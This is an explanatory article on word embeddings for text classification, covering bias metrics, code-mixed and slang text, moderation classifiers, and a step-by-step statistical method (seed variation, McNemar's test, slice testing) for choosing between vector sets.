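In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT, a score for bias in word vectors, predicts bias in a classifier that uses them. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, then made many versions with more or less bias, either by removing sentences from the corpus or by adjusting the trained vectors. For each version they calculated WEAT, trained a system on the frozen vectors, and measured the gap in its precision or recall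 between two groups. The systems either detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets or worked out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference resolution).

They found no correlation that held across tasks, languages and methods. For English hate speech, the classifier's precision differed between hate aimed at men and hate aimed at women, and even the direction of that gap depended on how the vectors were trained. Before any adjustment, the classifier was 10 points more precise on hate aimed at men with fastText vectors, but 4 points less precise with word2vec vectors. Both sets of vectors were trained on tweets.

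Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the word lists often measured a different bias from the one in the test. For example, a list about mathematics and the arts may not predict whether a system assumes that doctors are men. They instead took their word lists from the test data, made 45 versions of the vectors and calculated rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps. Each cell gives the correlation for the precision gap, then the recall gap.

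| System and groups compared | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, stereotyped and reversed occupations | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.91, 0.91 |
| The same, with grammatical clues in the sentence | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.89 |
| Hate speech, tweets aimed at men and at women | −0.11, 0.33 | −0.14, 0.21 |
| Hate speech, white-sounding and African-American-sounding tweets | 0.24, −0.20 | 0.09, −0.13 |

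For coreference, the correlation was strong with matching lists but close to zero with the standard lists that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had used. For hate speech, it was weak even with matching lists. All eight hate-speech correlations had the sign that Katô and Miyao expected if biased vectors cause biased predictions, so there may be a small real effect, but only one was statistically significant.

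Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks explain the difference. A coreference system has to link a pronoun to an occupation, which is close to what WEAT measures. A hate-speech classifier judges a whole tweet, and a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. Even for coreference, there could be a gap of about 10 points of F1 when the WEAT score is 0.

For the last row of the table, Katô and Miyao deliberately varied how close African-American-sounding words were to hateful ones. The weak correlations suggest that this closeness affects the classifier less than the labels do. They are also a reason for caution about neighbour lists, which rely on the same cosines as WEAT. We can infer little about a classifier of whole messages from the Spanish neighbours of *solo* in the Twitter set, unless the classifier's output depends heavily on that word.

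### Messages that mix two languages

People who speak two languages often use both in one sentence, which linguists call code-mixing. A classifier for code-mixed text needs vectors for both languages that work together. These can be trained separately on each language and then joined, or trained on mixed text.

Large collections of mixed-language text are scarce, so Pratapa, Choudhury and Sitaram (2018) generated their own in *Word Embeddings for Code-Mixed Language Processing*. They started with about 4.5 million English sentences and their Spanish translations, and produced mixed versions using linguistic rules for where a speaker can switch language. They then chose sentences that switch languages about as often as real mixed text, added the original sentences and trained word2vec on the result.

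They compared these vectors with three existing methods on classifying sentiment in 2,103 English–Spanish tweets and labelling parts of speech in 982 sentences of conversation among Spanish speakers in Florida. In the second task, they also scored the labels at the points where the language changes.

| Vectors | Sentiment (F1) | Parts of speech (accuracy) | Parts of speech at language switches |
|---|---|---|---|
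| No pretrained vectors | 54.4 | 84.5 | 74.0 |
| Separate sets, joined using a dictionary | 57.6 | 84.7 | 75.0 |
| Trained to give translated sentences similar vectors | 64.3 | 82.0 | 70.6 |
| Trained to predict neighbours across translations | 61.5 | 84.4 | 73.8 |
| Trained on generated mixed text | 64.6 | 84.9 | 75.3 |

Only the vectors from generated text did well on both tasks. Their 7-point lead over the dictionary method on sentiment is fairly convincing, but they beat the second method by only 0.3 points. Pratapa and colleagues tested on a tenth of the tweets, about 210, so 0.3 points is less than one tweet, and their scores varied between runs by about 2 points. Newer test sets are larger. *Neither Here Nor There* (2026), for example, evaluates models on 3,000 Hindi–English tweets.

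Pratapa and colleagues also generated text by joining English and Spanish fragments at random. Vectors trained on it scored 56.0 on sentiment, against 64.6 for vectors trained on the rule-generated text. This suggests that words from the two languages need to appear together as they do in real sentences, not just be in the same corpus. The Spanish in Stanford's Twitter corpus may therefore be of limited use for mixed messages if most of it comes from tweets written entirely in Spanish. *CS-Embed at SemEval-2020 Task 9* (2020) argues similarly for training on real mixed text, where words used together across a language switch will get similar vectors.

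Pratapa and colleagues point out that generated text can miss changes in meaning. English *school* can mean a place of education, a group of artists or a large group of fish, but in mostly Spanish text it nearly always means the first. Static vectors trained on a mixed corpus would reflect mainly that sense, while vectors trained on translated English sentences would keep more of the others.

### Models pretrained on tweets

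Contextual models should handle multiple senses better than static vectors, but the choice of training corpus still made a difference when *A Study of Slang Representation Methods* (Kolla, Ilievski and colleagues, 2022) compared models on three kinds of tweet classification. The original BERT learned from Wikipedia and books. BERTweet, from 2020, has a similar design but learned from about 873 million tweets posted between 2010 and 2019. The table shows the models' accuracy.

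| Model and pretraining text | Sentiment | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, Wikipedia | 62.0 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| fastText, two slang dictionaries | 65.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| BERT, Wikipedia and books | 63.2 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| BERT, Urban Dictionary only | 69.6 | 79.5 | 75.5 |
| BERTweet, tweets | 70.4 | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| BERTweet, tweets and then both dictionaries | 70.1 | 85.6 | 79.7 |

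BERTweet beat BERT by 7.2, 5.0 and 1.9 points in accuracy, more than most of the gains from swapping one set of static embeddings for another. The gap on offensive language is larger in F1 than in accuracy. BERT had an F1 of 0.495 there, below fastText's 0.550 and BERTweet's 0.675. Some of BERTweet's lead may come from the size of its corpus or its vocabulary.

BERT has no out-of-vocabulary words in the usual sense, because it splits an unfamiliar word into pieces from its vocabulary, but those pieces may carry no useful meaning. For example, it splits *lol* into *lo* and *l*, while BERTweet keeps the word whole. Kolla and colleagues tried adding entries for slang words to BERTweet's vocabulary, and accuracy fell on all three tasks, by 1.9 to 3.9 points. An entry helps only if the word appears often enough in training for the model to learn its meaning, and each slang word appeared at most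 three or four times in the dictionaries' examples.

Kolla and colleagues conclude that the slang dictionaries helped only static vectors, but in their table BERTweet also gained 3.2 points on hate speech from the same dictionaries. They report only one score per setting, so it's hard to say whether that gain is real. The remaining errors they list involve words such as *sick*, which can mean ill or excellent, and spellings such as *wazzzup* and *heyyyy*.

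Contextual models still have the dialect problem, as we would expect if it comes mostly from the labels. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, and found that its average toxicity score for African American English was 1.8 times its score for standard American English. Its scores for "identity hate" were 8.8 times as high.

### Current language models and moderation systems

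As of late 2026, large language models handle much slang well, but smaller moderation classifiers still change their decisions when someone rewrites a message in a mix of two languages. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) reports that large language models have been very effective on many slang tasks with few or no examples. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) compared such models with six lists of opioid slang on hand-labelled tweets. Because lists and static vectors go out of date, the study also replaced the slang in some tweets with invented words to test whether a model could recognise the topic from context alone. Most static sets would have no vector for an invented word, but fastText would build one from its spelling, as it did with *nmhbu*.

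*CNeo-Bench* (2026) covers new words in Chinese, and *KoNeoBench* (2026) and *KoAGE* (2026) cover them in Korean. *CodeMixBench* (2025) tests language models on mixed-language text across 18 languages.

In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT to detect hate speech in English. Their system allows a post if its hate score is below 0.031, flags it above 0.80 and sends the rest to a human reviewer. They chose these thresholds using English posts, then tested the system on 3,017 posts in English and in machine-generated Tamil–English versions with the same meaning.

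| Outcome | English | Tamil–English mix |
|---|---|---|
| Posts sent to human review | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% |

The decision changed for 26.5% of the posts. Fewer hateful posts got through, so someone who looked only at missed hate speech would think the system had improved. But the reviewers' workload doubled and false alarms rose by half. The unfamiliar wording probably made very low scores rarer, so fewer posts, hateful or not, fell below 0.031. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried running both versions of a post and sending it to a reviewer whenever the two decisions differed. This reduced the automatic errors but increased the reviewers' workload further.

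The researchers removed about a quarter of the generated posts because their meaning had changed, the text was malformed or the label no longer fitted. Some of the remaining changes could still come from imperfect rewriting. Multilingual BERT is old and small by 2026 standards, so we can't tell from these figures how the strongest current language models would do.

*Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (2026) addresses a related problem in mixed Indian-language posts, where existing toxicity tools can be unreliable. It trains a system called ToxGate to set how much weight to give each tool on a given post. The study compared ToxGate with an ordinary classifier by measuring what share of the tenth of posts each system ranked most likely to be abusive really were. When the systems were trained on one Hindi–English collection and tested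 on another, the share was 88.3% for ToxGate and 84.6% for the ordinary classifier. Averaged over all the settings, the figures were closer, at 94.5% and 93.0%.

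## How to test whether the choice of vectors matters to a given classifier

Before building their tool for comparing vector sets, Boggust and colleagues interviewed 13 people who use embeddings in fields from machine translation to biology and literary studies. Eleven compared embeddings by picking a few items, such as words or proteins, and reading their nearest neighbours. Many worried that their choice of items was unprincipled. People who chose words they expected to differ thought they might miss surprises, and others feared that reviewers would accuse them of cherry-picking. Many therefore also tested the embeddings on a downstream task, though one called this "embarrassingly empirical" because it gave less insight than the neighbours did.

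The tool ranks all words by how much their neighbours differ, so users don't have to pick words themselves. In a trial with 15 people, participants took 1 minute 16 seconds on average to find the first difference they considered meaningful, compared with 8 minutes 13 seconds in an ordinary coding notebook. One said the tool let them "know right away what embeddings to use" in a downstream task. The trial doesn't support that claim, because nobody trained a classifier to see whether the differences mattered.

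The six steps below are for someone who is choosing between two vector sets, A and B, and has labelled messages to train and test on. The first step needs no training, so it can rule out a poor choice with little work.

### Step 1: Measure coverage over running text

Coverage over running text is a better guide than coverage over distinct words, because a classifier encounters common words more often than rare ones. *Self-Taught Convolutional Neural Networks for Short Text Clustering* (2017) reports both for three collections of short texts. Its vectors covered 77% of the distinct words in a set of search-result snippets but 95% of the running text. The figures were 85% and 97% for Stack Overflow questions, and 97% and 99% for biomedical text.

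If 95% of the words in a dataset had vectors and the rest were scattered at random, 46% of twelve-word messages would contain at least one word without a vector. Some systems drop these words before averaging, as *A Comparison of Word-based and Context-based Representations for Classification Problems* (2019) did with tweets about health, so it's worth counting the messages that have no words left.

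The next step is to list the most common missing words, since many will be missing only because of how the program cleaned the text. KDnuggets' *Text Preprocessing Methods for Deep Learning* (2021) advises cleaning the messages in the same way as the text behind the vectors. For vectors that keep capital letters, it looks up *Word* if *word* has no entry. It also replaces digits with # signs, as the makers of some vector sets did, but Stanford's script for tweets replaces numbers with a tag. Each set therefore needs its own cleaning rules, or the test will partly measure the mismatch in cleaning.

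The order of the rules matters too. The KDnuggets article removes punctuation first and expands contractions last. This order turns *i'll* into *ill*, which no longer matches the list of contractions. The word still counts as covered because *ill* has a vector, but in a set trained on Wikipedia, that vector represents *ill* in the sense of sick.

The name of a corpus is a poor guide to how well its vectors cover a dataset's words. *Comprehensive Analysis of Aspect Term Extraction Methods using Various Text Embeddings* (2019) tested systems that identify the product features mentioned in a review. Vectors trained on Amazon reviews covered laptop reviews less well than expected, while Stanford's 840-billion-token web vectors missed only 4.23% of the distinct words.

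### Step 2: Inspect the words that drive decisions

A word's strange list of neighbours doesn't matter if the word hardly affects the classifier. For a linear classifier on averaged vectors, a word with vector *v* in a message of *n* words adds θ·*v*/*n* to the log-odds score, where θ is the classifier's weights. Summing the absolute value of this contribution over all the messages gives the word's total influence. With other classifiers, we can delete the word and measure how much the score changes.

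Suppose every message has twelve words. *Solo* has θ·*v* = 3 and occurs in 4 messages, so its total influence is 1. *Love* has θ·*v* = 1.5 and occurs in 200, so its influence is 25. *Love* is therefore the word to check first, even if the neighbours of *solo* are much odder. It makes sense to rank the words separately for A and B, because a word may strongly affect decisions with only one of them, and then to compare the neighbours of perhaps the top 50 from each ranking. These lists suggest which messages to examine, but only the later steps show whether the classifier's answers change.

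*Effect of Text Processing Steps on Twitter Sentiment Classification using Word Embedding* (2020) found that using only the ten most important words in a tweet gave 98.33% of the accuracy of using all its words. Ten words are most of a typical tweet, so the small loss is not very surprising.

If the classifier fine-tunes its vectors, the vectors to inspect are the fine-tuned ones. Boggust and colleagues compared fastText vectors before and after a network learned sentiment from film reviews. *Bore* was close to *carrying* before training, which looks like a problem for a sentiment classifier, but close to *boring* afterward. *Generous* became more negative, which they traced to reviews such as "I'm being generous giving this movie 2 stars".

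### Step 3: Train the same classifier on each set with several seeds

The comparison should change only the vectors and keep the same labelled examples, test messages, treatment of missing words and, where possible, vector length. Yang and colleagues gave each missing word random numbers within one standard deviation of each column's average, so that the random vectors had about the same scale as the real ones.

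The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, needs tuning separately for each set of vectors, using examples outside the test set. Leszczynski and colleagues found that very low and very high rates tended to produce the most disagreement, so a rate tuned only for A could make B look unstable.

Every run should also have its own random seed. Leszczynski and colleagues found that disagreement rose slightly, particularly for word2vec, when the two classifiers in a pair had different seeds. Separate seeds are more realistic, because anyone who retrains a classifier on new vectors months later will probably not reproduce the old run exactly.

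### Step 4: Compare disagreement between sets with disagreement between seeds

Retraining alone can change several per cent of a classifier's answers, so a difference between classifiers trained on vectors A and B means little until we know how much two runs on A differ. *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (2026) applies the same rule to scores when it compares four embedding models, and disregards any difference smaller than the variation between seeds.

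In an invented example, a classifier sorts 2,000 test messages into two categories. We train it five times with vector set A and five times with B. On average, two runs with the same vectors disagree on 120 messages (6%), and a run with A and a run with B disagree on 180 (9%). The choice of vectors therefore seems to have some effect beyond that of the seeds, but it doesn't account for all 180 disagreements, since changing only the seed produces about 120.

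To check whether the extra disagreement is due to chance, we can ignore which runs used which vectors and split the ten runs into two groups of five in all 126 possible ways. For each split, we subtract the disagreement within groups from the disagreement between them. If the actual split by vectors gives the largest difference, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/126, or 0.8%. The test needs at least four runs per set to reach the usual 5% threshold. Three runs per set can be split in only 10 ways, so the probability can't fall below 10%. Four can be split in 35 ways, which lowers the minimum to 2.9%.

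The disagreements show only that the answers differ. Suppose that in one typical pair of runs, the classifier on A is right on 94 of the 180 disputed messages and the classifier on B on the other 86. The classifier on A then gets 8 more of the 2,000 messages right, so its accuracy is 0.4 percentage points higher.

### McNemar's test

The standard test for a gap like this is McNemar's test, according to Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. It ignores the messages that both classifiers get right and those that both get wrong, since these can't favour either. If the two were equally good, each remaining message would be like a coin toss, and we would expect a split close to 90/90. The test measures how far the real split is from even:

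$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Here *b* is the number of messages that only the classifier on A gets right, and *c* is the number that only the classifier on B gets right. The −1 corrects for counts being whole numbers, though some software leaves it out. If the two classifiers are equally good, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

For the 2,000 messages, the statistic is (8 − 1)²/180 = 0.27, far below 3.84. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 60% of the time.

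The number of items on which two classifiers disagree matters as much as the gap in their accuracy. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives two cases in which one classifier is 99.7% accurate and the other 99.6% on 10,000 items, a gap of 10 items. In the first case, the more accurate classifier is right on 11 of the items they disagree on and the other is right on 1. In the second, the counts are 25 and 15. If the classifiers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as the first would be very unlikely (a probability of 0.6%), but one at least as uneven as the second wouldn't be unusual (about 15%).

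A result below 3.84 doesn't prove that A and B are equally good, because the test set may be too small to show a difference. With 180 disagreements, A would have to win by at least 104 to 76, a gap of 1.4 points, to pass the threshold. For an 80% chance of passing, the true gap would have to be about 1.9 points. Card and colleagues similarly estimated about 1 point for a well-known test set with 1,821 items and 1.6 points for another with 1,725. *NLPStatTest* (2020) notes that such calculations are rare in language research but standard practice in psychology and clinical trials. They are most useful before anyone labels the test set, when it's still possible to make it bigger.

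McNemar's test compares two finished classifiers, so it doesn't measure the variation that comes from the choice of training items or from randomness in training, such as the seed. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, lists both among four sources of random variation, along with the choice of test items and wrong labels. He advises using the test only when the variation it doesn't measure is small. In the example, seeds account for much of the disagreement, so we should repeat the test on other pairs of runs and check that the results favor the same vectors.

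Dietterich recommends a different procedure for methods that are fast enough to run ten times. It splits the labelled data in half five times, each time training on one half and testing on the other, then swapping them. This directly measures the effect of the training examples, but each classifier learns from only half of the data.

The calculation also changes with three or more categories, because both classifiers can be wrong in different ways, which makes *b* + *c* smaller than the number of disagreements. McNemar's test compares accuracy, so it doesn't suit a task scored by F1. *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* uses a randomisation test for F1 and precision. In this test, a program swaps the two classifiers' answers on a random half or so of the messages, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often chance produces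 a gap as large as the real one. Dror and Reichart (2018), in *Appendix*, list suitable tests for other language tasks.

### Step 5: Test slices

An average over 2,000 messages can hide a large effect on a small group, so the next step is to repeat the comparison separately on messages with slang, messages in other languages and messages with ambiguous words. A list of slang terms easily picks out the first group. A language classifier can find candidates for the second, but a person should check them because such classifiers are unreliable on short messages.

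Arora, May and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Embeddings*, give a way to pick out ambiguous sentences in a sentiment task. (This is a different group from the Arora and colleagues who derived the formula for mixed senses.) For each word, they calculate how often the training sentences that contain it are positive, and average these shares over the sentence to get *p*. The ambiguity is then the entropy:

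$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 when *p* is 0.5, meaning the words don't help predict the label, and 0.47 when *p* is 0.9. This measures ambiguity about the label, which can differ from ambiguity about meaning. To catch sense shifts, we can also make a slice of messages that contain the influential words from step 2 whose neighbours differ most between A and B.

In the invented example, 150 of the 2,000 messages contain slang. The classifiers disagree on 30 of these, and the one trained on B is right on 24.

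| Messages | Number | Disagreements | A right | B right | Gap in accuracy | McNemar statistic | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 180 | 94 | 86 | A ahead by 0.4 points | 0.27 | 60% |
| With slang | 150 | 30 | 6 | 24 | B ahead by 12 points | 9.6 | 0.2% |
| Without slang | 1,850 | 150 | 88 | 62 | A ahead by 1.4 points | 4.2 | 4% |

The overall gap is small because two larger gaps nearly cancel. B is clearly better on slang. The evidence that A is better elsewhere is weaker, since running three tests gives three chances of a false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 1.7%. The slang result still passes, but the result for the other messages doesn't. For the same reason, it's important to choose the slices before looking at the results. With 40 slices, about two should pass the 5% threshold by luck.

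The better choice then depends on how many of the messages the classifier receives contain slang. If these gaps are accurate, A and B would be equally accurate overall when slang messages make up 10.5% of the total, and B would be more accurate above that. In the test set, they make up only 7.5%. Some mistakes may also be more harmful than others. If a moderation system wrongly removes harmless slang, that might justify choosing B even if its overall accuracy is slightly lower.

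Small slices can reveal only large effects. With 30 disagreements, the split must be at least 21 to 9 to be significant, a gap of 8 points on 150 messages. With fewer than 25 disagreements, the usual practice is to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) does. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found this exact test too cautious and preferred a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For a 7–1 split, the exact test gives 7.0% and the mid-p test 3.9%.

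The labels in each slice need checking too. Sap and colleagues found that annotators misread a dialect, and a classifier can score well on a slice with such errors by repeating them.

### Step 6: Recheck as language changes

A vector file stays the same while people's vocabulary changes, so the results of these steps go out of date. The easiest check is to repeat step 1 every month or so on recent messages and read the list of common missing words. This finds new words but not new meanings of existing ones. For example, *galaxy* had a vector both before and after Samsung used the name for its phones, so it would not have appeared on the list.

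Catching new meanings requires labeling recent messages. A sample of 200 gives a rough estimate of accuracy, because a classifier that is right on 85% of them could easily have a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 90%. It's more efficient to run the old and new versions of the classifier on the same sample and apply McNemar's test to their disagreements.

It also helps to record how often runs with different seeds disagree. Engineers told Leszczynski and colleagues that instability made it hard to recognise real shifts in their data. If the seed alone changes 6% of the answers, a monthly update that changes 6% is not evidence that language has shifted.

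### Remedies and their costs

If one set of vectors is clearly better on the messages that matter, the simplest remedy is to retrain the classifier with it.

| Remedy | When it helps | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the vectors | Words have the wrong sense for the task but are common in the labelled examples | Hardly changes words that are rare or absent in those examples |
| Join A and B into one longer vector per word | Each set is better on different messages | More memory, and more weights to learn |
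| Train vectors on the task's own kind of text | The language is unusual and there is plenty of unlabelled text | Collecting and cleaning the text, then repeating the work as it ages |
| Use vectors built from pieces of words, such as fastText | Many missing words are misspellings or variants of known words | Gives misleading vectors to abbreviations such as *nmhbu* |
| Use a contextual model | The same word needs different readings in different messages | Much more computation per message |

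In the worked example, joining the sets is a natural first step, since B is better on slang and A may be better elsewhere. Stanford's table of 200-number Twitter vectors is about 950 megabytes, twice the size of its 300-number Wikipedia table, although a program can load only the words it needs. The test should also compare the joined set with a single set of similar length. Li and colleagues found no significant improvement from lengthening their vectors beyond 300 numbers, so extra length alone may add little, but that is worth confirming for each task.

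Vectors trained on in-domain text gave large gains on film and product reviews but did worse than general vectors on several smaller collections, so it's best to treat a newly trained set as a third candidate and test it with the same six steps.

Arora and colleagues measured how much a contextual model adds by training the same classifiers on frozen BERT vectors, frozen GloVe vectors and random vectors. On six sentiment and sentence-classification tasks, GloVe scored 0.9 to 6.9 points below BERT, and random vectors scored 4.7 to 13.4 points below it. The gaps usually shrank as the number of labelled examples grew, so labelling more examples is sometimes an alternative to using a bigger model, though how much it helps varies widely. On one set of film-review sentences, BERT trained on 1/64 of the examples still beat GloVe trained on all of them, while on a set of opinion phrases from news,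 BERT no longer beat GloVe when trained on a quarter of the examples.

They also split each task's validation examples at the median for sentence complexity, ambiguity and share of words unseen in training. BERT's lead over GloVe was larger on the more complex or more ambiguous half in 11 of 14 comparisons, but about the same on both halves for unseen words. Poor results on ambiguous examples are therefore a better reason to switch to a contextual model than a high share of words missing from the labelled examples.

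Time is the main constraint on running BERT. Arora and colleagues put it at about 10 milliseconds per sentence on a graphics processor, so processing a million messages one by one would take nearly three hours. Memory is not an obstacle, since BERT takes up 440 megabytes, slightly less than the Wikipedia table.

Newer models have similar trade-offs. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) compares models that turn whole passages into vectors. The best at finding relevant documents was a commercial model that took 7 to 14 times as long as the open ones and charged for each query. Other models did best on other tasks, so Baidya chooses by task first, then by speed. A contextual model should get the same slice tests as A and B, because a model trained mostly on edited text can still do badly on slang.

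### When to leave the vectors alone

Changing vectors is unnecessary if predictions from A and B differ about as often as predictions from two seeds, no important slice shows a reliable gap, and accuracy on each of those slices is good enough for the job. The last condition matters because A and B can give a slang message the same wrong label.

A gap can also be real but too small to act on. With a million test messages, McNemar's test could detect a gap of a tenth of a point, which may not justify retraining a classifier and checking everything that depends on it. If both sets of vectors do badly on the same kind of message, swapping one for the other is unlikely to help. Reading 50 of the shared mistakes is a quick way to find out whether the cause is missing words, too few labelled examples of that kind, or wrong labels.
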